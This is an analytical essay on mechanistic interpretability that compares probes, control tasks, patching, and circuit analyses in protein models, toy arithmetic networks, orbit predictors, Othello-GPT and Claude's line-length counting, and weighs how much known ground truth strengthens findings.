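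Simon and Zou tested a prediction that could distinguish between two interpretations of three features in the protein model ESM-2. The features are active at the amino acid glycine when it repeats at every third position, as it does in collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons. They might represent this repeating pattern or just glycine. If they represent the pattern, increasing them at one glycine should make the model more likely to predict another three places later. The researchers tried this in a sequence of seven amino acids with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places after it, and the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position increased.

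When the researchers increased three ordinary glycine features instead, only the prediction at the edited position changed. This comparison rules out the simpler interpretation, and the experiment shows that the model can use the pattern features to predict amino acids elsewhere. The effect of the pattern features continued into later repeats, getting weaker each time. The researchers chose this very easy case because success was simple to measure. They say steering more complex biological properties remains difficult.

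In language models, a similar argument explains why a model asked to repeat one word many times often drifts into unrelated text. People knew about this failure before anyone could explain it, so an explanation that only fitted the failure would not have been a prediction. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation that also implied something new.

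Language models direct a surprisingly large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. Yona and colleagues found that an early attention layer helps to identify this token, and later neurons then greatly increase the size of its activations. The early layer can recognise the first token because that token has only itself to attend to. At later positions, the layer's output is a weighted average,

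output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where each *v* is the information from one token and the weights α add up to 1. If every token is the same word, every *v* is the same, and the average is simply *v*, whatever the weights are. The hundredth copy therefore looks just like the first, and the network treats it as a sink too. If a different token comes before the copies, the match is no longer exact, but it gets closer as the copies accumulate. With equal weights, one different token and 99 copies give an average that is 99% *v*.

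In this explanation, the trouble arises because the early layer can't tell the tokens apart, not because they repeat. A sequence of different tokens that the layer treats alike should therefore cause the same trouble. Yona and colleagues built such sequences and found that they disrupted the same circuit. An account based only on repeated words wouldn't have predicted this. A broader account, that any sufficiently strange text confuses a model, might have. Ruling it out would require a comparison with equally strange sequences whose tokens the early layer can tell apart.

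The researchers also predicted that the failure would disappear if they stopped later tokens from becoming sinks. They made a targeted change to the model that did this, and it largely fixed the problem without harming general performance. The rival explanation, that the strangeness of the text caused the failure, gives no reason to expect this improvement, because the text was just as strange as before.

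## Does agreement with known facts reveal the mechanism or only the representation?

Researchers have tested few findings with predictions like these. More often, the case for a finding is that it matches something people already know, such as the location of a binding site or the route an agent later takes. The reasoning from such a match to a claim about how the network works has five steps:

1. A feature inside the network matches an independently known fact.
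2. The match is too close to be luck.
3. So the network represents the fact.
4. So the network's output depends on that representation.
5. So the network computes its output in the way the fact suggests.

Suppose a feature in a protein model is active at nearly every known zinc-binding site and nowhere else. We can establish this match using a database of known sites and rule out chance with a statistical test. But the model might predict hidden amino acids without using the feature, or use it in a way unrelated to how zinc binds. Knowledge of proteins directly supports only the claim that the feature matches the sites more closely than chance would explain. Finding out whether the model uses the feature, and how, requires evidence about the network.

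### When the probe does the work

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a powerful one can learn to compute the labels itself from almost any activity that preserves the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) from the activity of ELMo, an early language model.

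For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a past-tense verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers had just made them up. To get them right, a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

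| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons has the best accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but it learns random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduces accuracy and makes the result much more informative.

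Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on a version whose layers had never been trained. The second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained version, but it had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the other two relied more on recognising individual words, which is often enough to guess the part of speech. A comparison with random weights, like the one Simon and Zou ran on ESM-2, would have missed this difference.

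A probe with low selectivity may still have found something the model represents. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task like this one comes entirely from the probe. Random tags still depend on which word is present, and a language model represents that information.

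A good control therefore has to test for the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than matching probes did on the shuffled ones.

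Protein researchers could use the same idea by shuffling binding-site labels among proteins in the same family. A feature that tracks only the family would match the shuffled labels just as well as the real ones. The test would work only in families where some members lack the site.

### A patch that opens a new path

Patching can test whether a network uses a representation, but the result can mislead when the representation is a direction across many neurons, because the researcher first has to find that direction. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction automatically until patching along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

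Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply copies its input *x* to its output. The units take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output, like unit P in the two-pixel network. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. The whole signal passes through unit 3.

Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The patch changes the sum of these units from 1 to 5, its value in the other run, and leaves their difference and unit 3 unchanged. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for an input of 5, but the patch produced it by using the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2, without changing unit 3, which normally carries the signal.

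Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, looking for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. Patching along the best direction reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A similar removal made much less difference for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make GPT-2 favour the wrong name on average, and by 127.5% after the removal.

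Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which members of their team had developed. They calculated that the trimming test would also reject unit 3 in the small network, even though everyone agrees that unit carries the signal. After trimming, patching moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

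That figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than the original. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the trimmed direction to that length changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so unit 3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, trimming makes every direction the same. This makes the small network poorly suited to testing the remedy, though it demonstrates the problem well.

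Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds: genuine representations can include some activity that later weights ignore, so failing the trimming test doesn't prove that a direction is misleading. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the roles of the three units depend partly on how the hidden layer is described, since rotating its axes makes the misleading direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, however, an equivalent redescription would have to mix activity from separate components.

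The two teams also disagree about whether the MLP result matters. Patching along that direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with effects of that size could together change the answer. But the teams largely agree about where the information is. Each found a single direction in the residual stream that changed the answer in 70% or more of cases.

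A successful patch along a trained direction therefore shows that a researcher can use that direction to control the output. To show that the network normally relies on it, the researcher should also patch the whole component and test the direction on examples that were not used to find it. Wu and colleagues criticise another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts. In the Sokoban agent, researchers could use the path channels to make edits without depending on a probe's direction.

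### One sum, several algorithms

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that feature analysis describes activity in isolation, while many behaviours come from components interacting across layers. Arithmetic is a good test of how much this matters because people can check every answer.

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this and concluded that they turn addition into rotation. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Rotating one by the other gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can calculate this with the identity

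cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer, at angle *C*, the score cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is highest for the right one. With 113 numbers, the size in one well-known version of the task, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. A single circle hardly separates them, so the networks combine several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. Nanda and colleagues traced these steps in the weights and activations and confirmed them with ablations.

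In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks do modular addition with the same circles but a different method. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points instead of rotating. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again.

The two methods differ when the numbers are far apart. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the Pizza gets no answer from that circle, while the Clock still does. A Pizza network can still get every sum right by using its other circles, so accuracy doesn't reveal which method a network uses. Nor does a probe that looks for circles, because it will find them in both. The difference shows up in how far the network scores the right answer above the others as the gap between the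 two numbers changes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, but argues that the networks share a more abstract algorithm. Both claims can be true, since two networks can share an abstract algorithm and carry it out in different steps.

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks that learn groups, which are sets of reversible operations that can be combined. For example, rearranging five cards one way and then another always gives the same result as some single rearrangement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed that these networks use a generalisation of the Clock. In this account, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a table of numbers that can describe a rotation in several dimensions. It then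 multiplies the two matrices and selects the rearrangement that fits the product.

Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the top card to third place. If the first rearrangement does that and the next moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined rearrangement.

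Both accounts agree with every entry in the group's multiplication table, so the table can't be used to choose between them. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) tests explanations with proofs, which use the network's weights as well as the right answers. If an explanation captures what a network does, it should help someone prove that the network is accurate with less work than checking every input. The paper offers a fuller account that yields such guarantees for many of its networks, but not all, and reports that the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

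Researchers are still studying even modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) re-examines exactly how a trained two-layer network computes the right answer from its circular representations of the numbers.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also match the facts of a domain extremely well without learning the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated records of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

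Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it a little further to predict the force. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

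This experiment measures what the network readily learns from extra training, which is only indirect evidence about how it predicts orbits. The network might calculate something like force in a form that the extra training didn't use. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because, if several descriptions of the planets can be read from the activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses.

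Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give a striking example of that weakness. They first looked for the cause of the earlier failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It had learned only a rough map. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers exact coordinates for a simpler case, one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the orbit, which is an ellipse:

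| Past positions available | Force (best R²) | Ellipse (best R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the network given two positions works like Newton, calculating the force and then the next position. The one given 100 positions works like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them. It fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve. It also predicts better over long stretches because it is less sensitive to noise.

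Someone who had probed the second network only for force would have found an R² of 0.9 and might well have concluded that it represents gravity. That would be true in a sense, because the force and the ellipse are mathematically related, so a network that tracks one will carry a lot of information about the other. Comparing the two descriptions makes the result informative.

But Liu and colleagues' conclusion also relies on probes. A better test would change the activity that represents the force and check whether the planet's predicted path bends as Newton's laws require. In the network with 100 positions, changing the representation of the ellipse should have a larger effect than changing the one for the force.

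### How many explanations fit?

Comparing two candidate mechanisms doesn't help if there are thousands of others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidates in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching every neuron to a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value is consistent with the neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each.

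Interventions also failed to show which algorithm a network used. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing the neurons affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

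These counts exaggerate the problem, partly because they treat two circuits as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from a little added noise, so many interpretations can fit. The two-pixel networks had the same problem until the half-lit image distinguished them. Real domains have far more inputs, and each one could rule out a wrong account. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

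One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. For example, Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues think a similar answer resolves the dispute about patching, since a direction can be useful for controlling behaviour even if it misdescribes the mechanism.

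A realist can correctly reply that every network has one complete computation, which anyone can read from its weights, and that there are several explanations only when we simplify it. But researchers publish the simplified explanations. Choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Stricter rules might do better, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

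### What the known facts add

Domain facts still help researchers identify the mechanism by letting them design tests that would have different results under rival accounts. Someone who knows how modular addition works can compare sums of numbers that are close together with sums of numbers that are far apart to distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. In the indirect-object task, researchers can swap the order of two names and know that the answer should stay the same, but it's much harder to change only the sarcasm in a sentence.

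Exact facts also let researchers show that an interpretation is wrong. "Force" has a formula, so Vafa and colleagues could see that their network's version was nonsense. But a researcher could interpret a feature label like "tension between characters" loosely enough to fit almost any result.

The opposite risk is that researchers find only what they already have a name for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's account of orbits, and their test couldn't have revealed that a network was fitting ellipses. Simon and Zou chose autoencoders for protein models by how well they matched Swiss-Prot, which favours features that correspond to known biology.

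Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal, a category that players have little reason to name. A score based only on the number of correct boards would have counted these reconstructions as plain mistakes.

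## Is it the ground truth, or size and design, that makes some findings stronger?

The explanations of curve detectors and Sokoban plans go deeper than most explanations of language models. Both concern subjects with exact facts, but any of several other advantages could explain the stronger results. The Sokoban agent is small, does only one thing, and has hidden layers laid out like the board. The curve team could draw as many test images as it liked, spent months on ten neurons, and chose neurons that looked promising.

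Some cases have only some of these features. Arithmetic has exact answers, but the language models that do it are large and general. Othello has exact rules, but Othello-GPT, a network built like a language model and trained on the game, has no layers laid out like the board.

### Two accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to find a circuit with a faithfulness of 96%. A few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and MLP neurons in the later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

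Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. One such rule can't give the answer, but several together can. In an invented example, one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets all three boosts. The team calls this a bag of heuristics.

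The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule, then silenced the neurons of one type at a time. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other sums. This selective drop is good evidence that the model uses the rules. However, the researchers drew up the types after looking at the neurons, and they wrongly predicted that the model would have fewer applicable neurons for the sums it got wrong. It had more, though those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

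Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third. They found that the models represent a number *a* with a straight line and four circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. Its coordinates are

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

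The circle with *T* = 10 gives the last digit, for example, and the one with *T* = 2 shows whether the number is even. When the researchers patched only these nine coordinates into GPT-J, the effect was 86% as large as patching in all the activity at that position. With a nine-term polynomial, it was 37% as large. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

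Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock, the rotation method known from toy networks. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices together, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the input to each of these neurons with a formula based on the helices preserved about 75% of the performance.

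Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, the step that would make the method a Clock. Finding a helix for each input and another for the sum doesn't rule out the rival Pizza method. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B.

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule and also reads the circle with *T* = 2. The accounts differ mainly on how neurons behave in the layers that build the answer. Those neurons might multiply cosines, as the trigonometric identity requires, or they might apply many separate rules whose combined output happens to lie on a helix. Looking for products of cosines would test this directly. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also sorts earlier work into algorithmic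 and heuristic accounts, and tries to connect them by describing addition in Llama 3 8B layer by layer.

Two teams could check every answer, but they still disagree about how GPT-J does addition. In toy networks that do modular addition, researchers have traced much of the computation to the weights. The answers are equally exact in both cases, so something else must explain why the toy networks are better understood. Size may be the reason, but GPT-J also learned to do thousands of other things. Training a network as large as GPT-J only on addition would show whether size or the range of tasks is the main obstacle.

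How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Both teams studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that processes one digit at a time has to combine the digits, so it may use a different method for the same sums.

### Counting the characters in a line

Old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a line will end, a language model has to track how many characters are on it, how many will fit, and how long the next word is. This is hard because the model's input doesn't include the length of each token.

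Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew every count exactly. Ten features, found with a relative of a sparse autoencoder, track the number of characters so far in the line. Each responds to a range of counts, much as each curve detector responds to a range of orientations. The model's activity for successive counts traces a twisting curve that fits almost entirely in six dimensions.

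Some attention heads compare the count with the line width. Their weights rotate the curve for the count until it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the width. A head therefore responds most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. One head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads have different offsets, and together they give a precise figure for the characters remaining. Later layers compare this figure with the length of the next word.

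The team tested most of these steps. Deleting the six dimensions greatly increased Claude's prediction error at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the activity for the true count with the average activity for another count changed whether Claude ended the line. After finding one of the comparing heads, the team correctly predicted that there were others.

The team also designed an attack based on how some of the counting heads behave. These heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of changes to computer code they attend to the symbols "@@" instead. When the team inserted "@@" into an ordinary sentence, the heads attended to it and Claude no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect on the prediction. The few that seriously disrupted it mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more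 attention away from the line break tended to disrupt it more. We wouldn't expect this pattern if odd symbols just confused the model in general, although the comparison used a single prompt.

This evidence is much closer to the Sokoban work than to the usual evidence about open-ended text. It shows what the model represents, that the model uses that representation, and much of how the mechanism works, some of it read directly from the weights. It doesn't explain how Claude estimates the line width from several earlier lines or how it handles multi-token words. Still, it shows that researchers can explain a computation inside a large commercial language model in detail.

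The team needed more than exact answers. It first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress because it was looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, it didn't know to separate the line width from the current count. Features found without labels helped it identify the right quantities, but dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on synthetic text.

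That is an informal before-and-after comparison of the value of easily generated synthetic inputs. A proper comparison would give two teams the same features and let only one generate test text. Arora and colleagues tried something similar with subject-verb agreement. They first found circuits using matched sentences, such as one with "the parent" and one with "the parents", then searched again without matching the sentences and still found compact circuits. But the sentences came from the same simple templates, so the second search was hardly a test on natural text.

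### Does a smaller model give a clearer answer?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the counting study on models that anyone can download. It allows a comparison across sizes while the task and the correct counts stay the same:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe for the count (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
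| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

The larger models have somewhat clearer counts here. If small size made representations easy to find, we would expect the opposite. But size isn't a reliable guide. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, and T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more than size. Gemma-3-4B's family predicted at least 63.9% of line breaks, yet the model's best probe reached only 0.491, lower than Pythia-160m's best.

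T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, so these results concern only representation. The layers where the count was easiest to read were also later than in Claude. In the three strong models where T-Tech measured the curve, it makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the 150-character lines in the test. The circular shape may therefore come partly from the range of counts T-Tech chose to average. Repeating the measurement with 80-character lines would help settle this.

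### Othello without a board

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that predicts the legal next moves in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far, without being given the board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the list doesn't directly show who owns which square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained the network, found that they could recover the board state from its activity and change its predictions by editing that activity. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that only non-linear probes had worked, which left some doubt about how much of the board state the probes were computing themselves rather than reading from the network.

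The problem was the labels. The first probes tried to tell black discs from white ones, but the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe can't correct for that change. Linear probes were almost perfect with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The researchers had known the true colour of every disc from the start, and this led them to probe for colour instead of whose disc it was.

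Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and used their directions to edit the network's internal representation of the board. The edits worked almost perfectly, and the network then predicted only moves that were legal on the edited board. This is a demanding test because the rules determine the whole list of legal moves. Editing in a random direction could disrupt the old list but would be very unlikely to produce the right new one. In the Sokoban levels with two routes, by contrast, some random directions were enough to make the agent take the other route.

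Othello-GPT's representations, and its use of them, are therefore at least as well tested as the Sokoban agent's. How it works out the board is less clear. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, it uses many independent rules, each covering a small area, though the researchers couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. The many-rules explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that networks trained on Othello often confuse boards that allow the same next moves.

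The design of the networks may explain the difference. The Sokoban agent applies the same kernels at every square, so it has to learn only once how to extend a route to the right. Othello-GPT has no built-in way to reuse a rule at another square and may have to learn the same rule many times. One reader argued in a comment on the post that a bag of heuristics could be close to the best this architecture can do. If that is right, the network may have no short explanation, even though the rules of the game are exact.

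A good experiment would swap the designs by training a convolutional network on Othello boards and a text-style transformer on Sokoban moves. If researchers could compactly explain the convolutional networks for both games but neither transformer, the network's design would explain the stronger findings.

### How much of each network is explained?

Size and coverage are hard to compare across these networks. Convolutional networks reuse their weights, so weight counts underestimate how much computation they do. The figure for the Sokoban agent is calculated from its published design: three layers, four sets of kernels for each of three inputs, and 32 × 32 kernels of nine weights in each set. It excludes the parts that process the board and output the move.

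| Network | Size | What researchers have explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | About 330,000 weights in its recurrent kernels | Labels for 75 of 96 channels (78%), and the typical role of many kernels | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| InceptionV1 | 1,056 neurons in its first five layers | Weights for only a small part of the network | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Smallest ESM-2 | 8 million weights | Database labels for under 20% of autoencoder features | Simon and Zou |
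| Leela | 109 million weights | Piece movements for up to 78 of 360 attention heads (22%) | Jenner and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT | 8 layers | The state of the board, and some of the rules that compute it | *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* |
| GPT-2 small | 144 attention heads | 26 heads (18%), for one type of sentence | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-J | 6 billion weights | About 1% of neurons, for addition | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
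| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion weights | Rules for 91% of the top 1.5% of neurons in 16 layers, for arithmetic | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Ten of 10 million features for the character count, plus related families | Gurnee and colleagues |

The Sokoban figure covers the agent's whole task, while the figures for language models each cover one task out of a vast number. A circuit with 1% of the neurons may explain addition well without explaining what the other 99% do. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their account is the most detailed yet for a network of such complexity. They concede that language models are more complex, but argue that the algorithms researchers have explained in them are simpler, with fewer steps and connections. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude apply to one prompt at a time, whereas an explanation based on weights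 applies to every input.

The table fits the idea that small, specialised networks are easier to explain in full. It can't show that ground truth is unimportant, because the Sokoban agent is small and specialised but also has ground truth. The table lacks an equally small and specialised network whose task has no exact answers, such as one trained only to judge whether a sentence is polite.

### Effort and selection

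People tend to work hardest where they expect to find an answer, so the effects of effort are hard to separate from those of ground truth. Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric analysis took a lot of researchers' time. T-Tech's results suggest that without such work, labels can be wrong even when the true positions are available throughout. Its automatically written labels for position-tracking features often sounded plausible but missed that the features tracked position. A fair comparison between domains would need equally skilled teams with the same tools and hours.

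Selecting which cases to study makes every domain look better. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be crisper. This is sensible for finding a mechanism, but the resulting case studies won't be typical of the model. Both arithmetic teams similarly limited their patching experiments to sums that the models got right. The Sokoban researchers avoided some of this selection by reporting on all 96 channels, including the 21 they couldn't label, but they had chosen a network that people already suspected of planning. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to draw tasks and units at random from each domain before looking at them, then publish the failures along with the successes.

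### Do simple domains flatter the methods?

A sceptic can argue that we learn little from success on these tasks about the behaviour people most want to understand. Researchers know which intermediate quantities to look for when a model adds, but not when it decides to flatter a user. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that findings from toy arithmetic networks apply to general language models, even for arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their geometric approach gets difficult when a concept isn't a known quantity that varies smoothly. They relied on features alone for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing the next word.

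The reply is that researchers should first prove their methods where they can catch the errors. T-Tech could see that a feature's label was wrong because it knew each token's position. Catching the same error would have been much harder for a feature that tracked sarcasm. The failed linear probes for Othello and the failed first attempt to explain Claude's line breaks were also useful, because in each case people could tell that something was missing.

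I think the reply is right that a method that mislabels a character counter shouldn't be trusted to identify deception. But I also agree with the sceptic that a method that labels the counter correctly has passed only an easy test. Researchers could measure how well success carries over by settling every detail of a method on tasks like counting and Othello, then applying it unchanged to language models with planted objectives.
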